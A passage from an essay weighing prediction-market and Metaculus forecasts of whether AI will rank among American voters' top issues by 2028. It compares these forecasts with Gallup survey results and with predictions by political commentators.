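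Other markets set a higher threshold. In April 2026 Manifold gave a 73 per cent chance that AI would be among voters' top five issues in 2028 and a 52 per cent chance that it would be in the top three. A month later the top-five figure had fallen to 64 per cent. That market uses the share of people who call an issue extremely or very important, and people can choose any number of issues. Khoja was more cautious in *AI and Its Consequences*, offering to bet at 45 per cent on AI reaching the top five and at 85 per cent on it matching abortion as an issue.

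The most useful forecast of this competition is Metaculus' *What percentage of Americans will consider AI or advancement of computers/technology*, which asks how many will name either as the most important problem in Gallup's survey in January 2028. The estimate was 11.7 per cent in July 2026, down from 19.3 per cent in 2025. Even the lower figure would put AI ahead of immigration's share in October 2026.

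Forecasters on the same site did well over a shorter period. The Metaculus question *What percentage of Americans will identify computers/technology advancement* had an estimate of 1.15 per cent for the end of 2025, and the result was no more than 1 per cent. This question was much easier because forecasters only had to expect no change.

People who write about AI politics tend to expect AI to become a bigger issue. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge*, predicted in March that AI would be a key issue for voters that year. Their prediction held for campaign advertising, but voters put other issues first. The day after the midterms, Lehane (2026), in *2028*, declared that AI would be the number-one issue of the next presidential election. He is OpenAI's chief global affairs officer and was urging candidates to adopt an AI agenda, so he had an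 interest in persuading them. Axios expects candidates opposed to AI in both parties by 2028, but warns that a new war or an energy shortage could upset its whole forecast.

A figure near 12 per cent in January 2028 looks too high unless a dramatic event comes first. Subjects that rose that far within about a year, such as terrorism in 2001 and coronavirus in 2020, did so after such an event. A recession that most people blamed on AI could raise the figure that far, because they might name AI as the problem instead of the economy, as many seem to have named the virus in 2020. An AI accident that killed many people could raise it that far within days, and would also be more likely than a recession to turn attention to catastrophic risk.
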